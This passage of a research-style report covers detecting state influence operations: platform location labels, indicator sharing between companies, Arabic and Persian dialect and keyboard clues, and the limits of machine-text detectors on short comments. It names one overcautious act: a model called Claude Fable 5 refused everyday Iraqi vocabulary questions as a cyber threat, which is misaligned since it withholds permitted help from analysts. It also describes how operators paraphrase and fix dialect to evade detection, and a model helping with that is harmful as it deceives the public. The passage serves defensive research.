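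The labels soon produced evidence about Iranian operations. Dawn's *New X feature reveals surprising origins of Trump fan accounts* (2025) reports that BBC Verify examined two accounts that claimed to be in Dundee and Glasgow and supported Scottish independence. X placed both in the Netherlands but showed that they connected through the Android app in Iran. The operators had probably used a VPN with a Dutch server, which changed their apparent country but not the app information. Both accounts later switched to showing only a region. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found an Iranian app label on another account that the Clemson team had long suspected, according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025). These labels are good evidence because they match suspicions researchers had formed by other means.

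Inside Iran, X's location labels can be almost the reverse of what an investigator would expect. Iran has blocked X since 2009, so most people there need a VPN to use it. Middle East Forum's *How X Exposed a Tale of Two Internets in Iran* points out that an ordinary Iranian may therefore appear to be in Bulgaria or Texas. Accounts X correctly placed in Iran often belonged to people with "white SIM cards", which give selected users unrestricted internet access. RFE/RL's *New X Feature Exposes Who In Iran Is Bypassing State* reports that these users appeared to include hard-line lawmakers and two news agencies affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards. Iran International's *New X location feature fuels dispute over unequal internet access in Iran* (2025) describes the anger over these privileges.

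A rule that treated every mismatch as suspicious would therefore flag a student in Shiraz and clear a government propagandist in Tehran. It would also fail to distinguish the student from a PRISONBREAK account, because X might place both abroad, the student because she uses a VPN and the account because its operator is abroad.

The evidence from the Gulf is weaker. Arab News' *We should support global campaign against hiding identities on social media* (2025) says that people who claimed to be Saudi were foreigners posting from Turkey, Britain, Yemen and elsewhere. Alansari, in *X Update Exposes the Origin Locations of Accounts Behind Negative Campaigns*, describes dozens of such accounts as part of coordinated campaigns against Saudi Arabia. Both are opinion pieces in the Saudi press, and neither explains how it reached its conclusions. A country label doesn't establish nationality or coordination,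 and Saudi critics of the government have reasons to live abroad. Even a correct label can have an innocent explanation. For example, The Jerusalem Post reports that an anti-Israel account based in Saudi Arabia said its founder was an American working there.

Some of X's location labels were misleading from the start. The Israeli government called a man posting from Gaza a fake, apparently because X connected his account to Britain's app store. He replied with a video of himself in front of tents and explained that he had studied in London in 2012. Michigan Public also reports that X placed three NBC journalists in countries they had recently visited. Soon after launch, X removed the information about where accounts were created because, according to Axios (2025), it was not fully accurate for old accounts. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, promised that an update would make the tool 99.99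 per cent accurate, but Fortune (2025) says nobody could independently verify that figure. Even perfectly accurate IP data would not reveal where a VPN user is.

Operators can exploit the same weakness. The location labels on the roughly 19,000 suspected bots that posted about El Fasher were scattered from Switzerland to Costa Rica. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* argues that this made the labelling system useless. That is true for judging any one account, but across the whole network such a scatter could be a clue if genuine users of the same Arabic hashtags were concentrated in Sudan, Egypt and the Gulf. Creation dates were easier to interpret. Of 5,881 accounts active on one of the hashtags, 4,787 had been opened within the same five months.

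*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of what a location mismatch means, though only for accounts that claimed to be in the United States. It compares 4,100 accounts that X placed elsewhere with 4,100 that X placed in the country. The mismatched accounts had posted more about cryptocurrency and more scams, but did not lean further left or right. After the location labels appeared, their activity fell by 13.1 per cent relative to the matched accounts. The fall was 24.4 per cent for accounts in Asia and 29.2 per cent for those in Africa. Accounts in Europe showed no clear change, perhaps because more of them belonged to Americans who had moved. Many mismatched accounts are therefore probably commercial frauds or ordinary travellers, and Chuai and colleagues advise platforms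 not to punish an account for a mismatch alone.

The labels also endanger some of the people targeted by influence operations. Users can show a region instead of a country, but Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) found no way to hide the location completely and warns that this could expose journalists and activists who have fled abroad.

### How companies share indicators

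An indicator is a trace that another investigator can search for, such as a domain name, an email address or an account name. Meta publishes lists of indicators on GitHub and sends some leads directly to other companies. A company that receives a domain name can look for accounts that post links to it, even if its investigators can't read the language of the posts.

In 2026, Meta alerted OpenAI to the Russian network in Africa, and OpenAI told Meta about the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that Russian operators promoted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of it. They also used VPNs because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia.

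Meta then found 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts, and about $6,400 in advertising paid for in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta had the payment records and OpenAI had the Russian prompts, but neither company could have seen the other's evidence.

Tips have also led Meta to networks in under-resourced languages, including the Pakistani military's. Google's threat analysts tipped Meta off about an Iranian network that targeted Azerbaijan and Turkey. Meta removed the network in 2025 and found links to Storm-2035. Sharing tips may therefore make up for some of a platform's weaknesses in a language, if another company has noticed the network first.

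A false lead can spread the same way, and two companies relying on the same tip may seem to confirm each other. Meta says it investigates every lead independently before acting. It also shares some findings with governments. According to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), it told US law enforcement about the Iranian network that posed as Americans. Police can demand bank and phone company records that no platform can see.

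### Do these signals transfer?

Server addresses and device records don't depend on the language of a post, so they transfer between languages better than any signal based on text, but they transfer less well between countries. Thousands of Iranians may use the same VPN server, which can make their accounts appear to share a login address, and more people share phones in poorer places. A system tuned on American users could therefore wrongly connect more Persian speakers, even if it analyses no text. Meta publishes no error rates that would show whether this happens.

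Outside researchers can check few of these traces. They can repeat part of the Endless Mayfly investigation by looking up an analytics tag on a Turkish-language website. Meta's research archive lets approved researchers study what removed networks had posted publicly, but Meta does not publish login and device records. The decisive records on the networks that Meta traced to Iran in August 2026 may exist only inside the company.

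## Language clues that a human analyst can read

Outside researchers can at least read an account's posts. If the wording doesn't fit the person the account claims to be, it may have come from a foreigner, translation software or a chatbot, or from a genuine user with unusual habits. Such clues can help show that an identity is false, but they are weak evidence of whether the account works with others.

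### An account from Basra

Suppose an account named Zahra claims to belong to a schoolteacher in Basra, in southern Iraq. Her vocabulary is the easiest clue to check. Iraqis say *hassa* for "now", so *dilwa'ti* would suggest an Egyptian writer and *halla'* a Syrian or Lebanese one. An operator who learned Arabic in Cairo could make this mistake, and so could a chatbot told only to write "colloquial Arabic". But a real teacher in Basra might also say *dilwa'ti* if her mother were Egyptian.

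Zahra's use of *hassa* doesn't place her in Basra, because people in Baghdad say it too. Many sentences don't even reveal a region. In *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) found that 56 per cent of 978 dialect tweets were acceptable in more than one of five regions, and 12 per cent in all five, as judged by readers from 11 Arab countries. If Zahra's comments are similar, there is about a 6 per cent chance (0.56⁵) that five of them would all fit more than one region. An analyst should therefore read more than one or two, and look for strongly dialectal posts, which narrow the search better than long ones.

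The analyst should also ask more than one reader. *NADI 2024* (2024), a dialect identification competition, notes that Arabic speakers' ideas of what counts as their own country's dialect vary with their background and whom they have met.

Zahra may avoid dialect and write every comment in *fusha*, the formal Arabic of news bulletins. Translation software and chatbots tend to do this, but so do many real people when they want to sound serious. Fusha is therefore more suspicious in a joke or a quarrel than in a remark about energy policy. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a test of language models on Iraqi Arabic, describes a subtler fault called "fusha in disguise", a formal sentence with a few dialect words added. An English equivalent would be "The interruption of the electricity supply ain't acceptable, mate."

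Misunderstandings are stronger evidence than style. The Iraqi word *hwaya* means "many", but it resembles the formal Arabic word *hiwaya*, "hobby". If a neighbour complains of *hwaya* problems and the Zahra account replies about hobbies, its operator probably doesn't know Iraqi Arabic and has relied on a bad translation.

Grammar can also expose a translation. In Arabic, a man says "I'm tired" as *ta'ban* and a woman as *ta'bana*, while English and Persian make no such distinction. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) checked four models' translations by hand and found that when the English left the gender open, only one model often chose feminine forms, while the others defaulted to the masculine. If Zahra keeps using masculine forms for herself, the text may be a translation, or a man may be writing it. An operator can fix this by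 telling the model that the speaker is a woman.

### Persian letters in Arabic text

The character codes in a comment may show which keyboard its writer used. The letter *yeh* is U+064A on an Arabic keyboard and U+06CC on a Persian one, and the two look identical in the middle of a word. *Graphemic Normalization of the Perso-Arabic Script* (Doctor, Gutkin and colleagues, 2022) points out that the Persian *yeh* is an error in standard Arabic even when the word looks right. An analyst can paste an Arabic comment into a tool that lists character codes. If every *yeh* is Persian, an Iranian may have typed the comment.

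In Iraq, the *yeh* has other explanations. *Beyond Arabic* (2023) lists Sorani Kurdish and Urdu among the languages that use the same *yeh*, so Zahra could be an Iraqi Kurd. Iraqis also borrow Persian letters for sounds that formal Arabic lacks, such as the *ch* in *chan* ("was"), and some may use a Persian keyboard to type them. The borrowed letters make Zahra more believable as an Iraqi. Finding no Persian character codes wouldn't clear her either, because text pasted from a chatbot carries the chatbot's codes, whatever keyboard the operator has.

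The reverse clue, Arabic letters in Persian text, is even weaker. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) notes that collections of Persian text already mix the Arabic and Persian forms of *yeh* and *kaf*.

### An account from Shiraz

A second invented account, Kamran, claims to be a student in Shiraz, in southern Iran. The *Informal Persian Universal Dependency Treebank* (2022) likens formal Persian and the conversational form common in posts to two closely related dialects. Where a textbook has *anja* ("there"), *ketab-ha* ("books") and *khub ast* ("it is good"), a casual writer types *unja*, *ketaba* and *khube*. If Kamran writes *khub ast* in a joke about football, the account may be run by a foreigner who learned Persian from textbooks, or by a machine. One or two formal words mean little, because real writers mix both forms in one sentence, as *Automatic Standardization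 of Colloquial Persian* (2020) observes. The spoken forms don't confirm that he lives in Shiraz, since people in Tehran use them too.

Another clue in Persian text is an invisible character that separates two parts of a word without leaving a gap. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) describes how people often omit it or type an ordinary space in casual text. If Kamran uses it correctly in hundreds of hurried comments, an editor or software may be involved, though some students are careful typists.

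In longer conversations, Kamran might give himself away by mishandling *taarof*, the Iranian ritual politeness in which, for example, a guest refuses an offer before accepting it. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested people and five models from 2024 on role-plays. Where *taarof* was appropriate, native speakers responded correctly 82 per cent of the time, and no model exceeded 42 per cent in English. But in Persian, DeepSeek V3 scored 69 per cent, compared with 37 per cent in English. The 11 heritage speakers, who took the test in English, scored 60 per cent. The group is small, so the comparison is rough, but an analyst who relies on *taarof* might suspect a real Iranian raised abroad sooner than a chatbot.

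Invented proverbs are another possible sign of machine-written text. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests six models for expressions that sound plausible but do not exist in Persian. People also misremember proverbs, so a single odd one is weak evidence.

### Leftover chatbot phrases

A careless operator may leave a chatbot's remarks to the user in a post, such as "As an AI language model" or "Certainly! Here is the comment in Iraqi dialect." These remarks are strong evidence that a chatbot produced the text, but many genuine users also have chatbots polish their posts. A remark that reveals the request, such as "Here are ten comments from different residents of Basra," is much more incriminating.

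Stray formatting marks and sudden switches into English are weaker signs. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its list of errors for tests of recent models on Saudi dialect, but bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

### How AI has weakened these clues

Chinese-language operations no longer make an error that was once a reliable clue. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. They spoke to fact-checkers, journalists and officials and, in India, also to influencers and political consultants who made such content.

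Mainland China writes in Simplified characters and Taiwan in Traditional ones. Some Simplified characters stand for two or more Traditional ones, so conversion software can pick the wrong one. For example, one Simplified character covers both "hair" and "send out". The wrong pick produces a word that no Taiwanese person would write. Investigators in Taiwan long used such mistakes to identify influence operations, but AI now helps operators avoid them.

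Fluency itself then became a clue. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, noticed accounts that argued in Chinese on PTT, a Taiwanese forum, and also argued in good English about the United States. Tu thought real Taiwanese people could not have translated so quickly and so well. That reasoning gets weaker as ordinary people adopt AI tools, since a teacher in Basra can now turn her comment into good English in seconds. It was never reliable for diaspora users, who may write well in both languages without such tools.

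An Indian influencer told the researchers that varied captions from ChatGPT helped keep fact-checkers from noticing paid campaigns. These interviews are good evidence of what practitioners saw and did, but they don't measure how often investigators now miss an operation.

### How well models write Arabic dialects and spoken Persian

Language errors remain useful clues wherever models still make them. Jon and colleagues had models translate English into 15 Arabic dialects and formal Arabic. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's scores when they asked for "Arabic" and when they named the dialect.

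| Dialect | Asked for "Arabic" | Asked for the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Saudi | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| Iraqi | 5.9 | 14.6 |
| Qatari | 6.6 | 14.0 |

An operator who forgets to name a dialect will therefore usually get formal Arabic. The low Iraqi and Qatari scores are harder to interpret, because dialects have no fixed spelling and a good translation may share few exact words with the reference. In a human check of 100 Egyptian sentences, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96 out of 100 for dialect, although its BLEU score was only 23.6. EuroLLM, a smaller model, scored 93 for meaning but 36 for dialect. There was no such check for Iraqi or Gulf Arabic, and some models may have seen the test sentences in training.

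Models can also write fluent dialect from the wrong country. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, asked models to continue conversations in the dialects of 13 countries. GPT-5's replies scored 0.96 out of 1 for quality, but a language identification program matched them to the requested country only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The quality and country scores are both shaky, because GPT-5 judged the quality and the identification program is unreliable for Gulf dialects. Keleg and colleagues also found that many sentences fit the dialects of several countries.

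Newer models understand Iraqi Arabic very well. Alseelawi and Aljumaily's scores imply that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered almost every multiple-choice question about Iraq and Iraqi vocabulary. Most of the marks it lost were for extracting details from official letters. Their human judges have not yet scored how well the models write Iraqi Arabic, which matters more for Zahra.

Results for Saudi dialect look worse. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 scored between 43 and 53 per cent on Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues' 31 questions. These scores understate general ability because the questions mostly ask for explanations of idioms, and the researchers had revised or dropped any that a model answered perfectly. One phrase means "dash to the shop and come back" but literally reads "blue the grocery and come". Misleading framing, including the wrong register, made up 37 per cent of the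 errors, and fabrication made up 11 per cent. An analyst should therefore look for replies that miss the tone of a conversation as well as for false statements.

The *taarof* and proverb tests for Persian cover manners and idiom, but they do not show whether a current model can keep up natural spoken Persian over a hundred comments.

Poor dialect may now be better evidence of which model an operator uses than of whether they use AI at all. When Al Kautsar and colleagues asked Hala-9B, a small Arabic model, to translate into dialect, its output was almost entirely formal Arabic. An operator who runs a small model on their own hardware to hide prompts from a provider may therefore leave more language clues. Jais-2-70B, a much larger open model, scored 98.5 for Egyptian dialect in the human check, so an operator with enough computing power can hide their prompts without leaving those clues.

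### Weak models hamper both sides

A shortage of data in African languages hampers both attackers and defenders, which Schroeder and colleagues call a "double asymmetry". A model's factual and cultural mistakes can expose its personas, which limits fully automated campaigns. Defensive tools may flag harmless posts and miss hostile ones written in slang or coded language.

Operators have more ways around the problem than defenders, who have to understand whatever language the operators choose. Operators can write in a dominant regional or colonial language, mix languages, use images and video, or hire local people to correct the text. The Pakistani military's network fits the first pattern because it wrote about Balochistan in Urdu and English, though it may have chosen those languages for other reasons.

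Claude Fable 5 refused seven questions about everyday Iraqi Arabic words, including *hassa* and *khosh* ("good"), because its safeguards classified them as a cyber threat. It refused none of the questions in formal Arabic. An analyst who asked it to explain Zahra's comments could have been refused too.

Schroeder and colleagues do not measure whether operators or defenders lose more. For the larger Arabic dialects, the operators' handicap seems to be shrinking quickly as models improve. Defenders can use the better models too, but they still need people who know the dialect to check the results. In Sorani or Balochi, both sides probably still face large handicaps.

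### Hostile wording in past operations

Even if individual mistakes are disappearing, an operation's general tone might still identify it. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) examined 25 million tweets from seven campaigns that Twitter had attributed to governments, including two from Iran. A language model flagged 5,457 hostile or divisive posts in a selection of the tweets, and Ferrara then sorted them by target.

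In the two Iranian campaigns, 64 and 51 per cent of the posts flagged as hostile attacked states or their foreign policies. Two Russian campaigns mostly attacked religious, ethnic and similar groups, and two Venezuelan ones mostly attacked political opponents. Ferrara measured the differences between campaigns on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete separation). The differences were 0.51 for whom they attacked and 0.41 for the stories they told, but only 0.09 for how intense the hostility was. Intensity therefore does little to distinguish one operation from another, though Ferrara compared only posts already flagged as hostile, which probably made their intensity more alike.

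The study is weak evidence on whether wording carries across languages. Software translated 850 non-English posts into English before the model labelled them, which may have removed nuances of Arabic or Persian. A check of emotional vocabulary in the original language covered only 29 posts, all Russian. Even in English, the model's labels for anger and fear only weakly matched standard lists of emotional words.

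Ferrara also had no comparison group of genuine users. Many real Iraqis and Iranians attack foreign governments online, so an account that does the same may be repeating the Iranian government's messages or may simply belong to an angry person.

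## Detectors of machine-written text in Arabic and Persian

An analyst who can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote Zahra's comments might paste them into a detector, a program that estimates whether a text came from a language model. A detector needs only the text, unlike a watermark, which the model's developer has to add. The best detectors are almost always right on long texts similar to their training data. Zahra's comments are short, partly in dialect, and from a platform where most users are genuine, so a detector's results on them are much harder to trust.

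### Trained classifiers and predictability scores

Developers build a trained detector by collecting thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine" and adjusting an existing language model until it labels them correctly. They often start from XLM-RoBERTa or mDeBERTa, two fairly small models trained on text in about a hundred languages.

No one specifies which features the classifier should use, so it may learn the habits of particular models. *ALHD* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2025) compares the words that three models tended to use when writing Arabic. GPT-3.5 Turbo often used connecting words such as "without", while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command R often used *illi*, a colloquial word for "which". A classifier that relies on such habits may fail once an operator switches models.

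Other detectors need no labelled examples. They measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that models tend to choose likely words and people choose unlikely ones more often. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the usual measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

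Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the last two tokens had been less likely, with probabilities of 1/64 and 1/32, the perplexity would have been 11.3. The detector labels a text as machine-written if its perplexity falls below a threshold.

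Newer methods refine this idea. Binoculars, for example, compares a text's perplexity with how improbable one model's predictions are according to a second, closely related model. This helps with unusual subjects, which raise the perplexity of any text.

Some people ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a text, but this works badly. Khairallah and Zubiaga tried it with six small and medium-sized models, whose average accuracy on Arabic was 50 per cent, no better than chance. Larger models can do better, but their results vary. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 400 human-written and 400 AI-written Arabic articles. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 83 per cent of them correctly. GPT-4o almost never labelled human-written articles as AI-written, but it recognised only 15.5 per cent of the AI-written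 ones.

### Why the same threshold fails in another language

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how a model divides words. Most models' token vocabularies suit English best, so common English words are usually single tokens, while many Arabic and Persian words break into several. For example, the single Arabic word *wasayaktubunaha* means "and they will write it".

Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 4,096. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 4,096. If it is split into four tokens, its perplexity is the fourth root of 4,096, or 8. The word's probability is the same in both cases, but perplexity is averaged over the tokens, and the later ones are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. Heavy splitting therefore lowers perplexity and can cause a perplexity-based detector to label human-written Arabic as machine-written.

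When a detector's model has little training data in a dialect, it can mistake machine-written text for human writing. A model trained on little Iraqi dialect will assign a low probability to *hwaya* ("many") whether a teacher or a chatbot wrote it. This raises the perplexity of both texts, and detectors that rely on perplexity treat high values as a sign of human writing.

Persian training data covers some styles of writing better than others. *Matina* (Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad et al., 2025) describes earlier Persian text collections as small and made up mainly of blogs and news articles. A person's formal complaint may be very predictable to a model trained on such collections, and a chatbot's slang unpredictable, so a detector that treats predictable text as machine-written could get both wrong. A Persian word typed with an Arabic *yeh* may also get a different score, because it looks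 the same on the screen but may break into different tokens.

Nobody can say in advance whether splitting or thin data will matter more for a given dialect. A developer doesn't need to know this if they set the threshold using genuine comments in that dialect, ideally from before chatbots became common. A sample of 100 comments may be too small, because a detector that wrongly flags 3 per cent of genuine comments still has about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them.

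This problem is not visible in many published results. The AUC measures only how well a detector ranks machine texts above human ones, so it stays the same if every Arabic score shifts by the same amount. A detector could have an AUC of 0.80 in both English and Arabic and still wrongly flag far more human-written texts in Arabic than in English when the English threshold is used for both.

### Tests that include Arabic

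Early multilingual tests had limited Arabic coverage and mostly used formal writing. M4 had texts in seven languages, including Arabic and Urdu, but most of its non-English texts came from one type of source. SemEval-2024 Task 8, a competition that grew out of M4, covered nine languages. Its Arabic texts came from news and Wikipedia, and its multilingual part used only one or two text-generating models. MULTITuDE, from 2023, used eight models and 11 languages but contained only news. Its languages, listed in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025), include Arabic but not Persian. Developers could train on three of them, and Arabic was among the eight reserved for testing.

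In *MultiSocial*, Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on text closer to what influence networks post. They took about 58,000 human posts and messages in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp, and had seven models paraphrase each one three times in a row. The median length was between 9 and 18 words, depending on the platform. In Arabic, five predictability methods had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.82, even though their scoring models were trained mostly on English. Seven trained detectors had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97.

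The training data for those detectors included Arabic examples. When Macko and colleagues trained the detectors only on English Telegram messages, the average AUC was 0.96 in English but 0.81 in Arabic. Training on a mixture of English, Spanish and Russian raised the Arabic figure to 0.89 without more text. A developer without Arabic examples should therefore at least train on several other languages.

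*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 3.46 million texts in eight languages, including Arabic. The human texts, all from before 2022, came from academic writing, news, novels, Wikipedia, marketing pages and general websites. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max generated the machine texts. The scores are F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, averaged over human and machine texts. A detector that gives every text the same label scores about 33 out of 100.

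Arabic is not especially hard for detectors that have learned from it. Four representative detectors, trained on data in eight languages including Arabic, did best in Arabic. But when Wu and colleagues moved detectors from European languages to Arabic or Chinese, the average score fell from 65–75 to 40–55, although the trained mDeBERTa detector stayed above 95.

Khairallah and Zubiaga's collection is entirely in Arabic and contains 405,456 news articles, tweets and reviews in the formal language and several dialects. They trained ten detectors and tested them on text from sources that were not in the training data. The table compares their results with those of the other two tests. The figures from Wu and colleagues are for mDeBERTa across all eight languages combined.

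| Test | Measure | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko and colleagues | AUC in Arabic | 0.94–0.97 | 0.81 after training on English only |
| Khairallah and Zubiaga | Average accuracy | 97% | 99% on a new source of tweets; 62% on news when training had none |
| Wu and colleagues | F1 | 99.96 | 99.3 on a new generator; 97.6 on a new language; 96.0 on a new type of text; 73.4 after paraphrasing |

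The sharp drop in accuracy on news is the clearest sign that Arabic detectors can fail on unfamiliar types of text. Even the best of the ten detectors was right only 77 per cent of the time. News articles are typically longer and more formal than the tweets and reviews the detectors were trained on, and their style is one that models imitate well. Wu and colleagues found a much smaller drop on new types of text, perhaps because their training data still included five other types.

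The drop on new generators may be small only because the four generators in that test, all popular models from about the same time, write alike. None of the generators in these three tests is from 2026, so an operator who uses a current model will produce text that is less like the detector's training data than the text in these tests.

Paraphrasing is a more immediate problem because operators already do it. Storm-2035's operators had ChatGPT rewrite other people's comments, and running a comment through a second model takes seconds. Wu and colleagues also tried inserting invisible characters and misspellings. The trained detectors still worked well on the altered text, but methods based on predictability failed badly. A detector could delete invisible characters before scoring a text, but many Persian words are correctly spelled with one, so deleting them might distort genuine writing.

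Organised competitions have produced less impressive results. AraGenEval, in 2025, combined detection with a task on imitating an author's style with software, and AbjadGenEval followed in 2026. Khamis (2026), in *GATech at AbjadGenEval Shared Task*, trained a detector on the competition's 5,298 Arabic texts and got an F1 of 0.75 on the test. If half the test texts were machine-written and the score was for detecting those, flagging every text would have scored 0.67. The human texts in the training data averaged 632 words and the machine texts 303, so a detector could have done well on that data by learning to flag short texts. Such a detector would wrongly flag human-written comments, because they are usually short.

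### Missing Persian tests

MULTITuDE, *MultiSocial* and *DetectRL-X* all leave out Persian. AbjadNLP's *AbjadGenEval* announced Persian alongside Arabic and Urdu, but its overview reports no Persian results.

Urdu, which uses a similar script, is a rough comparison. Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025), in *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, trained several detectors on 1,800 human texts and 1,800 from Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Kimi. The best was right 91 per cent of the time. A Persian detector could probably do about as well with similar data, since the multilingual models that developers start from were trained partly on Persian text.

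It is harder to guess how well a detector would perform on Persian if its training data included no Persian examples. Macko and colleagues' trained detectors had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.98 in four European languages that were missing from their training data. All four use the Latin alphabet, and two of them, Slovak and Slovenian, have close relatives among the training languages. Persian has neither advantage, so the lower end of that range seems a safer guess. Even a good score on Persian news would be little evidence of how well a detector would work on replies to Iran International in conversational Persian.

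### Why short comments are difficult

A comment of 10 to 30 words gives a detector that relies on averages few tokens to work with. Suppose that surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to a token, has a standard deviation of 3 and is 0.5 higher on average in human writing than in machine writing. In an article of 500 tokens, the standard error of the average is about 0.13 ($3/\sqrt{500}$), so the difference is easy to detect. In a comment of 20 tokens, the standard error is about 0.67, which is larger than the difference.

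Some comments, such as "May God protect Iraq", are impossible to classify from the text alone because thousands of real people have written exactly the same thing.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of text length by cutting texts to 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. In Arabic, Russian and Chinese, scores were between 45 and 55 for the shortest texts, compared with 55 to 65 in the other languages. They rose to between 65 and 73 as the texts got longer, and the gap between the languages narrowed. The mDeBERTa detector was much less affected and still scored 96 on the shortest texts, though even these are longer than many comments.

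Other results suggest that trained detectors can handle short posts. Macko and colleagues found no clear effect of text length. Discord messages were the shortest, with a median of 9 words, and the easiest to classify. Khairallah and Zubiaga's detectors did better on tweets than on news.

The tweet result is probably partly due to length, though. A quarter of the texts in each tweet collection had at least 125 tokens, and the longest had more than 4,000. Hardly any real tweets are that long, so the models must often have written far more than the people they were imitating. A detector that had learned to flag long tweets would have scored very well in this test, but it would fail against an operator who asked the model for 20-word comments.

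Short text is therefore a serious obstacle for predictability methods, and a smaller one for detectors trained on similar short text. Training a detector for Iraqi or Gulf comments would first require collecting such comments. This is worth doing because many influence networks, including Storm-2035 and Bogus Bylines, produce comments in bulk.

### What one flagged comment is worth

Suppose that an influence network uses AI to write 1 per cent of the comments under an Arabic news outlet's posts, and that a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Among 10,000 comments, the detector flags 90 of the network's 100 and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

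In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The detector assumed in the example is a good one. Macko and colleagues set their detectors to flag 5 per cent of human posts and reported an averaged F1 score for all languages together. If the false positive rate stayed at 5 per cent in the test, the scores imply a recall of about 93 per cent for the best trained detector but only about 29 per cent for the best predictability method. With a recall of 29 per cent, fewer than 6 per cent of the flags in the example would be correct.

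The false positive rate matters even more, and it may well be higher in dialect. The closest measurements are for formal Arabic articles. Almohaimeed and colleagues ran 100 human-written articles through four commercial detectors. Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8 per cent, ZeroGPT 38 per cent, Isgen 57 per cent and Smodin 80 per cent. With only 100 articles, the true rate for Originality.AI could be from about 4 to 15 per cent. In the next table, recall stays at 90 per cent and only the false positive rate changes.

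| False positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Genuine comments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A strict threshold | 99 | 48% |
| 5% | The example above | 495 | 15% |
| 8% | Originality.AI on Arabic articles | 792 | 10% |
| 38% | ZeroGPT on Arabic articles | 3,762 | 2% |

If a platform deleted every flagged comment, most of those it deleted would be genuine, even with the strict threshold. A strict threshold usually also lowers recall. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Binoculars scored 75.9 at its best threshold and 59.8 at a threshold meant to flag only 1 per cent of human texts.

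### Genuine users who write with AI

So far, "false positive" has meant a flagged comment that a person wrote without AI. But people also use chatbots to fix their spelling, translate their opinions or make a complaint sound more formal. If a detector flags such a comment, it may have correctly detected AI use, but it could still be a mistake to treat the commenter as part of an influence network.

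Suppose 10 per cent of genuine commenters in the example write with AI. Even a perfect detector would then flag 990 genuine comments along with the network's 100, so only about 9 per cent of its flags would be on the network's comments. The problem will get worse as more people write with AI.

Light editing by an AI model can be enough to trigger a detector. Almohaimeed and colleagues asked ten models to change about 10 per cent of each human-written article. Originality.AI flagged 88 per cent of the articles as AI-written after Mistral or Gemma 3 had edited them. If every genuine commenter polished their text this way, and the detector treated comments as it did articles, it would identify fake comments no better than picking at random.

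That figure overstates the effect of truly light editing, because some models changed much more than they were told to. When Gemma 3 did the editing, only 45 per cent of all the different words in an original article and its "10 per cent" version appeared in both. For Claude Sonnet 4, the overlap was 89 per cent, and Originality.AI flagged 10 per cent of its versions, compared with 8 per cent of the unedited articles.

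Detection rates also depended on which model edited the text. Mistral's and Llama 4's versions both overlapped with the originals by about 65 per cent, but Originality.AI flagged 88 per cent of Mistral's and 29 per cent of Llama's. Almohaimeed and colleagues suspect that the detector was trained on the output of some models and not others. Whether a genuine Arabic writer gets flagged may therefore depend on which app they use to correct their grammar.

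One possible solution is to give AI-edited human writing its own category. When Wu and colleagues did so, mDeBERTa scored 96.8 on familiar data but 76.3 on languages missing from its training data. Better detectors could narrow that gap, but the category would still include both influence operations and ordinary writing, since operators edit with AI too. The Bogus Bylines articles, which ChatGPT revised from drafts, would be in the same category as a student's corrected essay.

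### Pooling posts from a cluster

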